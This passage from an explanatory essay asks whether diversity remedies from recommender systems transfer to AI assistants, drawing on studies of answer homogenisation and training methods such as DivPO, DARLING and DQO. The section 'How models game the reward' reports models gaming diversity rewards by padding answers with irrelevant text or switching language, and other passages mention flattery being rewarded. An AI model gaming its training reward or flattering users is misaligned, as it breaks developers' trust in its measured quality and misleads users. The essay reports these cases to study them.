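One reason to explore, collecting evidence the system would otherwise lack, therefore also applies to assistants. The other, keeping creators in business, applies only where an assistant recommends other people's work. That is becoming more common, and Han and colleagues cite OpenAI's shopping features in ChatGPT as an example.

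### Questions with right answers

The ideal assistant gives everyone the same answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?", so the comparison in the third premise between narrower answers and the all-Hesse reading list doesn't hold for such questions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many requests are like this. The researchers took short English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and had a model sort them. It labelled 26,070 prompts, about three quarters, as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single right answer. This probably overstates how often variety is useful, because the researchers kept only prompts of 15 to 200 characters, which excludes most pasted code and documents. They also counted requests to explain a concept as open-ended, although only the wording and examples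 of a good explanation can vary freely.

The value of variety depends on the type of request:

- Factual requests. Suppose a model correctly judges that one of two possible answers is right with 90% probability. If it always gives that answer, it will be right 90% of the time. If it varies its answers to match the probabilities, it will be right only 82% of the time. Variety is harmless here only on the surface, as when two programs have different code but do the same thing.
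- Advisory requests. Dhingra's example is someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should agree on verified facts, drug interactions and dangerous doses, but each should also present a range of treatments. If the assistant instead picked one treatment at random for each patient, the population would see all the options while most patients missed the one that suited them.
- Creative requests. Different answers to the same prompt can all be good, so variety between answers need not reduce quality. Here the comparison with recommenders is closest.

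Jiang and colleagues also found evidence for the third premise. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended prompts, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores correlated less well with people's average ratings when answers were of similar quality and when people disagreed. Training on such scores could turn a near tie into a clear winner. But part of the drop is statistical, because answers of similar quality leave less variation to predict, and a human judge's ratings would correlate less well too.

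The objection therefore limits the third premise to open-ended requests but does not refute it. It also means that applying the same variety setting to every prompt would make some answers worse.

### The same answer for everyone

Spotify's podcast test suggested that personalisation can narrow each person's listening while making people more different from one another. Assistants may instead make people more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call the echo chambers of recommenders the closest analogy to what they fear from language models, but they note a substantial difference, since recommenders optimise for each user while developers mostly tune language models to all users collectively.

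This difference weakens the argument from precedent the most. Aggregate diversity is the kind assistants seem most likely to reduce, and the recommender experiments provide the least evidence about its value because they varied individual people's feeds.

Researchers also disagree about how similar assistants' answers are. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 attempts at each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Identical answers would score 1, and answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

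Schaeffer and colleagues argue that almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that comparison. They scored pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

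About 80% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared it to a river, as did 90% of the original ones they re-examined. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell how much of this sameness comes from the models. The team tried to collect human answers from paid online workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

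*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors written by people with metaphors from models playing the part of many different writers. In English, every simulated collection was less varied than every human one, and the best simulation reached 75.3% of the diversity of the human collection. More randomness made the models' metaphors more varied but less fluent, and they were never as varied as people's. At least for metaphors, the models' outputs are more alike than the prompt alone would make them.

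Two experiments suggest that models' answers make people's finished work somewhat more alike, even though people edit, reject and combine what they receive. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) summarises a study by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that judges rated as more creative individually but that were more alike as a group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. A company tracking individual satisfaction would have seen the individual gains but missed the group's loss of variety.

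The best evidence on the other side comes from programmers. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model, from 2019 to mid-2026. He began with random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that let a programmer reproduce a program's random steps. The number 42 was already a popular choice, as a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a seed used it. Its share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and rose by about 1.2 afterwards. (The text of the paper gives 0.92, but in its regression that is the size of the increase.)

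The wording of the code also became more alike, especially variable names and the routines for loading data and drawing charts. But the contestants' approaches to the problem did not converge significantly over time. Burtch's explanation is that people specify the choices they care about, such as the algorithm, and leave the rest to the assistant, so only the choices they delegate converge on the model's defaults.

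This explanation also fits the story experiments, in which the AI supplied the ideas. But it has two limits. Kaggle rewards people for beating one another, which gives them a reason to differ. Approaches were also somewhat more similar in contests where more submissions appeared to be AI-written, although this effect was about half as large as the effect on wording.

### A loop through everyone's beliefs

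Qiu and colleagues worry that sameness could feed on itself. In their model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity from private, noisy evidence. The process works like this:

1. Each user forms a belief from their own evidence.
2. The assistant learns from all the users' beliefs and tells everyone the combined result.
3. Users treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, and become more confident.
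4. The assistant learns from these more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

The group settles on a false belief if

(number of users) × (the assistant's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the assistant) > 1

With 100 users, this happens once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. How easily trust reaches that level depends on how the assistant's trust in each user changes as the number of users grows. If the assistant gives all 100 users together the weight of one person, its trust in each is 0.01, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow and that fact-checking and outside knowledge counteract the loop.

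One simulation used 100 copies of a small language model that held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, their opinions gathered near one extreme. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can run in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people because the copies followed instructions about how much to trust the authority.

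Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in a year of real users' WildChat messages, covering 837,989 conversations. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. At each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards. The researchers then followed the heaviest 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to a loss after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The mix of tasks on the site could have changed around the same time.

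Personalising assistants wouldn't necessarily help. Gârbacea argues for it because tuning to average preferences serves minorities badly. Personalisation would give them what they want, and different people would receive different answers. But Gârbacea accepts that it could also create filter bubbles, and Qiu and colleagues say it would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A personalised assistant would also be more like a recommender, so the experiments on individual diversity would be more relevant to it.

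Defenders of the precedent can also point out that aggregate diversity sometimes matters to individuals. A novelist loses something if ninety-nine other novels have a village with the same name, and so does a student whose admissions essay reads like everyone else's, whereas a viewer's enjoyment of a film doesn't depend much on how many others saw it. This is a good reason to care about sameness, but it comes from the nature of creative and competitive work, and the evidence from recommender systems adds little to it.

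### Asking instead of being shown

A feed chooses what its user sees next, whereas the user of an assistant chooses the topic and can ask for five more, stranger answers. If variety is available on request, a narrow default does less harm than a narrow feed, which weakens the third premise.

People ask an assistant for alternatives only when they suspect they're missing something. For example, few Kaggle contestants probably wondered whether their random seed was the same as everyone else's.

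Asking for less common answers also helps only up to a point. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways. Two of the strongest told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would write and do something else. Among the answers they could classify by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were any good. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of how to prompt models for original ideas, likewise found that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas stayed close together. As the last section described, training can also leave a model unable to give the minority view even when asked.

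Search engines are a useful comparison because people ask them questions too. Carbonell and Goldstein designed MMR for search, and fewer Yandex searches ended without a click when results were more varied. Variety can therefore help people who ask a question, if the question leaves their intention unclear. But asking shifts responsibility for getting variety to the user. People who know they want alternatives can often get them, so the case for changing the default rests mainly on people who don't know they want them.

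### The price of a bad answer

Exploration budgets work for video partly because people can skip a bad video in seconds, whereas a bad answer about medication can injure someone. If an assistant received a million health questions a day and tried an uncertain answer on 2% of them, 20,000 people a day would receive advice chosen to help the developer learn. A small drop in average satisfaction would understate the harm, because a few people would bear nearly all of it. Dhingra accordingly treats consistency as the goal where safety is at stake.

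Feedback may also be harder for an assistant to get. Someone who flicks past five videos in a minute gives the platform five signals, while someone who asks an assistant whether to open a café might press a thumb icon or do nothing. In the earlier example, measuring a 5% click rate to within one percentage point took about 475 showings. If only one user in a hundred rated an answer, a comparable measurement would take 47,500 answers. Both points weaken the fourth premise as it applies to exploration.

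Developers can partly avoid this problem. They can generate unusual answers and show them only to paid raters, so that nobody acts on bad advice. They can explore on requests for village names but not on questions about medication. They can also use signals people give without rating an answer, as Chai did when it recorded whether users asked for a new reply. But raters don't live with the consequences, and asking for a new reply is itself an immediate reaction, so both methods bring back the problem that quick approval can differ from lasting value. Recommender-style exploration on live users is hard to justify for advice with serious consequences, but the objection is weak for creative requests, where the expected harm is small.

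### ChatGPT as a recommender of books, music and films

Several of these differences shrink when someone asks an assistant for ten films to watch. The answer is a list, nearly every film on it exists independently of the assistant, no single film is the correct answer, and a poor suggestion wastes an evening at most. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*. For each person in three standard datasets, they gave ChatGPT the items the person liked, told it to act as a recommender and asked for 50 more. They then compared the first ten with lists from conventional systems they had trained on the same data.

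They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both several generations old by 2026. The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate conventional system for each dataset. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the person liked are ranked near the top. Popularity is the average number of people in the data who had used each recommended item.

| Dataset | System | Accuracy | Share of catalogue recommended to anyone | Popularity |
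|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (2,234 titles) | GPT-4 | 0.093 | 45% | 40 |
| | Conventional | 0.048 | 68% | 7 |
| Music (1,507 artists) | GPT-4 | 0.283 | 63% | 102 |
| | Conventional | 0.315 | 55% | 153 |
| Films (1,862 titles) | GPT-4 | 0.182 | 30% | 96 |
| | Conventional | 0.283 | 40% | 100 |

Together, GPT-4's ten-title lists covered much more of the catalogue than those of a system that recommended only the most popular books, which used 17 titles in all. GPT-4 favoured popular books far more than the best conventional system did, but it favoured popular music less. Di Palma and colleagues define diversity as coverage of the catalogue across all users, so these figures describe aggregate diversity and don't show whether any one person's list was varied.

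The paper also reports high novelty for GPT-4, especially for books. But its two novelty measures count only items that the person went on to like, so they largely repeat the accuracy results. By one of these measures, a conventional system that recommended only 15 different books across all users was slightly more novel than another that recommended 2,141 much less popular ones.

ChatGPT also seemed to do well for people with ten or fewer recorded choices, which would matter because conventional systems struggle with new users. However, the published precision figures imply that the film test covered only about 13 people. GPT-4 found five films that they liked, and the best conventional system found three.

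GPT-4 may also have been trained on the answers. Di Palma and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a larger version of the film dataset. This could inflate its accuracy, although it did worst on films relative to the conventional systems.

Generating titles, unlike choosing from a catalogue, also risks suggesting items that don't exist. ChatGPT suggested 2,740 book titles that weren't in the dataset, some of which may have been real and others invented. These appeared only after 23rd place in its lists, so they didn't affect the top ten.

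Much of the variety across users probably came from the prompts, since each included a different person's history. If a hundred writers ask for a village name and say nothing else, the model has no basis for answering them differently. Di Palma and colleagues didn't test requests without a history, so their results don't show how much of the variety came from the histories, but they fit Burtch's finding that work stays varied where people specify what they want.

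## Lessons that carry over to assistants, and in what form

When someone asks ChatGPT for ten films, its developers could use MMR to vary the list, much as a film service would. But most requests call for a single piece of writing. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that the remedies transfer, therefore depends on what form each remedy can take when there is no list to vary.

### Long tests and better questions

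A holdout works the same way for an assistant as for a video service. Sigerson and colleagues, whose workshop discussed how to predict six-month effects from one-week tests, write that "a similar problem may exist for chatbots" when a developer changes the model or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. They are reasoning by analogy, since the long experiments they describe ran on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Pinterest.

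Two of the workshop's warnings apply especially to assistants. Participants said that early readings of a measure can be misleading after a radical change to an existing product, and replacing the model behind an assistant is such a change. They also said that retention is hard to measure when people renew a subscription at fixed intervals. If subscribers pay every 30 days, fewer than half reach a renewal date during a two-week test.

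Keeping a holdout group on an old model poses an ethical problem as well as an engineering one. OpenAI could hardly have kept a group of users on the flattering version of GPT-4o for six months to see what happened to them. A test of variety avoids this problem if both groups get the same model and only the variety setting differs.

Surveys about single items need a different form for assistants. As soon as a video ends, an app can ask whether it was worth watching, but someone who asked an assistant whether to open a café won't know for months whether the advice was good. A developer could ask a week or a month later whether the person acted on the answer and whether it helped. Few people would reply, so the developer would have to predict the missing answers, which platforms have found hard to do well.

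Surveys about single answers can't detect whether different users get similar answers, but developers can measure this without users by giving the model the same request a hundred times and comparing the results.

### Rewarding a varied group of answers

MMR and the DPP need several items to compare. Developers have those during training, because reinforcement learning samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers normally score each answer alone, just as early recommenders scored each item alone. Set-level training also accounts for how an answer differs from the others in its group.

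A slate goes to one person, who can choose from it, but no user sees the training group, and each user still gets one answer after training. The group represents the many people who might make the same request, so this remedy mainly increases aggregate diversity. The recommender experiments that found gains in retention, however, mostly varied what each person saw.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the pairs of answers that developers use for preference tuning. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

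1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Put the answers with scores near the top of the range in a good pool and those near the bottom in a poor pool. A threshold sets how far each pool extends.
3. Label the rarest answer in the good pool "preferred" and the most common answer in the poor pool "rejected".
4. Tune the model on these pairs in the same way as ordinary DPO.

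Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and the good pool includes every answer scoring 7 or more. The model proposes the village name "Oakhaven" five times, with a score of 10, and "Saltwick" once, with a score of 8. Ordinary DPO would train the model towards Oakhaven, while DivPO would train it towards Saltwick.

The researchers asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 times for a random person's name, birthplace and job. On average, 24% of the valid answers were distinct values. That fell to 9% after DPO on the model's own fresh answers and rose to 54% after the equivalent DivPO training. Any correctly formatted answer counted as good, so variety could hardly reduce quality. In a harder task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With a 30% threshold, the DivPO model's lists were 74.6% more varied than the DPO model's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. The untuned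 model then expanded such lists into one-paragraph stories. At the widest threshold, the stories contained 30% more distinct words than with DPO, but they scored lower than those the untuned model wrote from its own lists.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards each answer by its quality multiplied by its diversity. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier decides which of them say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it.

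In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, multiplying quality by diversity gives the "bug" jokes a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.9. Training then makes the "bug" jokes less likely and the others more likely. A unique joke with a quality of 0.5 would get a reward of only 0.5, so a weak joke can't get the highest reward just by being different.

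On a test that counts the different answers a model gives to open-ended prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.49 after DARLING. DARLING's answers also beat a reference model's in 55% of comparisons, against 49% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING did slightly worse, at 31.1% against 33.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

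One printed example shows a drawback that these scores may miss. A user asked for just one suggestion of the first shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The larger Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, its answers were more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but each one included the explanation that the user had said they didn't want.

### Determinants as a reward

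Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, adapted the DPP. Their method, DQO, turns each answer into an arrow that represents its meaning and fills a table L with the similarities between the arrows. It then scores the whole group:

Group score = sum of the quality scores + α × ln det(L + I)

The weight α sets how much variety counts. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without it, a single pair of duplicates would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which would break the training.

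Average distance between answers would be a simpler measure, but a model can score well on it with only a few clusters. Suppose a model gives two pairs of identical answers, with a similarity of −1 between the pairs. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the average distance is 1.33, while four unrelated answers, with similarity 0, average only 1. The determinant ranks the unrelated answers higher, at 16 versus 5. When the team trained a model to recommend a city to visit, average distance led it to recommend mostly two large cities. The determinant produced the widest range, and training on quality alone produced the same city again and again.

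DQO gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group, by comparing the determinant with and without it. By this formula, one of four identical answers earns 0.22 × α and an answer unlike all the others earns 0.69 × α. The researchers scaled quality scores so that the two parts would be comparable. They tested several weights on general instructions, with four answers per group:

| Weight on variety (α) | Distinct four-word phrases | Quality of one answer | Best of ten answers |
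|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

A person who sees ten answers does better with a reward for variety than without one, at every weight given to the reward. A person who sees only one answer does slightly better at moderate weights and worse at the two highest. YouTube found a similar rise and fall when it varied how strongly it diversified its homepage. On school mathematics, DQO, which uses a variety reward, solved 91.2% of problems when given ten attempts, against 87.9% without the reward. With one attempt it solved 76.3%, against 76.8%.

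### How models game the reward

Many diversity measures give a random list of books a high score, and a model in training can exploit the same weakness. When the DQO team rewarded only correct final answers in mathematics, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers look different from one another. When the DARLING team counted distinct phrases instead of distinct meanings, the model often switched language or commented on the question's difficulty in mathematics problems.

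*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a successor, MoDA, that guards against this. The system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, and all six roles answer each prompt. An answer earns credit for its distance from the nearest other answer only if its quality passes a bar. To set the bar, the researchers score five answers from the original model, take the lowest score, and add a fraction of the gap between the average and highest scores. For example, if the lowest, average and highest scores were 2, 5 and 7 and the fraction were a half, the bar would be 3. The bar screens out very poor answers but can admit ones below the original model's average. The method also penalises excessive length and answers in the wrong language.

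With Qwen3-8B, the average distance between answers to open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Without a role, the model gives an ordinary single answer, and its average score on seven standard tests in that mode rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. This partly answers the objection that one variety setting can't suit every prompt, although the service still has to decide which requests need a role. The service could also assign each author a random role, so that different authors would tend to get different village names.

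However, when the same model reasoned before answering, its quality score on one creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as its variety tripled. In the paper's example of success, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA gave six different titles, but they included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*, which suggests that a new repetitive pattern replaced the old one.

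The same paper retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B and found a much larger loss of quality than DARLING's own researchers had reported. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%. Scores on some other tests rose, so the average across all seven barely changed. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method well, but the result shows that how much a method reduces quality can depend heavily on the model and the data.

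Other work from 2026 extends these ideas:

- *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a group of stories separately for variety in genre, tone, style and the names that appear in them.
- *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a determinant credit like DQO's to the sequences of steps that software agents take.
- *Creative Priming* (2026) already uses a reward that multiplies quality by diversity as the baseline for a newer method.
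- *CreativeInstruct* (2026) works at the stage where models imitate examples, which is where Olmo's Think version lost most of its variety. Its examples combine text from a base model and a tuned one. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model for creativity, and quality changed little.

Developers can also keep variety without comparing answers. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, α for the spread of answers and β for staying close to the starting model, so a developer can raise one without the other. In the earlier example, where the starting model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer A, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%, whatever β is. Quality falls when α is large, so they recommend a middle setting.

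All these methods can make a model's answers more varied, often with little loss in measured quality. For open-ended requests, though, a reward model or another language model usually scores that quality. None of these tests measured whether the varied model served people better over months of use.

### Several options in one answer

An assistant can also show a single user a variety of answers. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, does this without any training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The method aims to counter "typicality bias", human raters' preference for familiar text, which tuning passes on to the model.

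The software can show the whole list, or it can spare the user the reading by drawing one joke at random according to the stated probabilities. Suppose it drew village names from a list of five with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Two authors would get the same name about 25% of the time, compared with about 90% if the model gave one name 95% of the time. But if the model always wrote the same list, a hundred authors would still share five names. The model also writes the probabilities itself, so they may not reflect how good or how common each option is.

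The DARLING paper (Li et al.) cites two evaluations which found that prompting for variety often lowers quality. One such prompting method, which puts random strings of characters into the model's reasoning, did poorly in tests of MoDA, a training method. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades normally, 16 with the random strings and 40 after MoDA training. The random strings also cut its score for following instructions from 79.7% to 61.9%.

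In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write several answers in one response, with a confidence for each. For an underweight patient with a fever who is coughing blood, it might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward rises with the number of correct answers in the list and falls when the stated confidences are wrong.

A simpler version without the confidence reward raised the average number of correct diagnoses to 0.79, from 0.62 when three separate answers were drawn from a model trained to give one. But its first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, down from 50%. Merely prompting the single-answer model for three diagnoses also lowered its accuracy to 42%, so the loss seems to come from the list format. The list helps a doctor who can order tests for all three conditions but hurts a patient who reads only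 the first line. This trade-off did not appear on short programming tasks, where the first program was correct 49% of the time, up from 29%.

Lists also take time to read. Someone reading 240 words a minute needs a few seconds for five village names, but more than twelve minutes for five 600-word wedding speeches. A developer can reduce the reading time by having the assistant offer one-line summaries and write out only the speech the user picks.

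MMR can work almost unchanged for someone who makes similar requests repeatedly. If an author asks for a new story each week, the assistant could write several candidates and choose one that is good and unlike the stories it has already given her. That would increase individual diversity, the kind the recommender experiments tested most, but the assistant would have to remember its earlier answers and write several drafts for each story it delivers.

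### Exploration away from users

Recommenders explore on live users because only users can show whether they like a video. Assistants can explore during training, where a poor answer harms nobody. *PRISM* (2026) explains that this exploration requires varied answers because, once a model's attempts are all versions of the same solution, the feedback gives no information about alternatives and the model stops improving.

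Suppose only one approach solves a problem, and the model tries it 1% of the time. Then only 8% of groups of eight attempts include it. In the other groups, every attempt fails and earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which attempt was better. If the model tries the approach 10% of the time, 57% of groups include it.

DARLING's results in competition mathematics fit this account. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a smaller model and 1.9 for a larger one. The gain resembles YouTube's finding that a model trained on exploratory data made better recommendations. Mathematics is a favourable case because software can check the answers. In story writing, exploration leads a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even if that is flattery.

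Developers can also choose which comparisons to ask raters for. The DQO paper links its determinant to "D-optimal design", a statistical method for choosing the most informative experiments. In a simple linear reward model, an information table A records what earlier comparisons have covered, as it does in LinUCB. A new comparison, which z describes as the difference between its two answers, multiplies the determinant of A by:

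1 + zᵀA⁻¹z

The added term is the square of LinUCB's uncertainty term without its weight α, so the most informative comparison is the one whose result is most uncertain under the model. If raters have already judged 99 pairs of stories that differ in length and only one pair that differs in setting, another pair on length multiplies the determinant by about 1.01, while another on setting doubles it. A pair of nearly identical answers has a z close to zero and adds almost no information, which is another reason to sample varied answers. This result is for a linear reward model, and real reward models are more complicated.

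A developer could also show two answers side by side to the person who asked and record which one they choose. One would always be the usual answer, so the user could ignore a bad exploratory one. Showing two answers would also bring back part of the benefit of a slate, since either might suit. But the user has to read twice as much, and people may still choose the more flattering answer. For medical advice, they may not be able to tell which answer is wrong.

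Random exploration on live users carries over least well, because a bad answer can do far more harm than a bad video, and a good answer is harder to reuse. An assistant also has no catalogue to pick from, so the nearest equivalent is to increase the randomness of its writing. When Slocum and colleagues did this with a tuned model, one of the two stories they print broke down into half-words and fragments of computer code.

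### What does not transfer

The gains that recommenders made through content makers carry over to an assistant only when it recommends other people's films, products or articles, not when it writes the answer itself.

| Remedy | What it did for recommenders | Form it takes for assistants | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tests | Revealed effects that grew or reversed after the first weeks | Keep the model the same and vary only its diversity for months | Analogy only |
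| Surveys about single items | Fewer complaints and a tiny gain in return visits at Meta | Ask later whether an answer helped | Analogy only |
| Varying a slate with MMR or a DPP | More daily viewers at YouTube, far fewer clicks at pass Culture | Reward varied groups of answers in training | More variety in laboratory tests, mixed effects on quality, no long tests with users |
| Showing several items | Covered different tastes and moods | Several options in one answer | More correct diagnoses per list, but a less accurate first one |
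| Exploration to gather data | A 0.07% gain in viewing time at YouTube | Varied attempts in training, chosen comparisons, paired answers | Gains in mathematics; the other two forms rest on argument |
| Random exploration on live users | Yielded useful data at a modest cost where the options were good | Little beyond low-stakes creative requests | Highly random text can become unreadable |
| Finding audiences for creators | More new videos found an audience | None, unless the assistant recommends others' work | Does not apply to generated answers |
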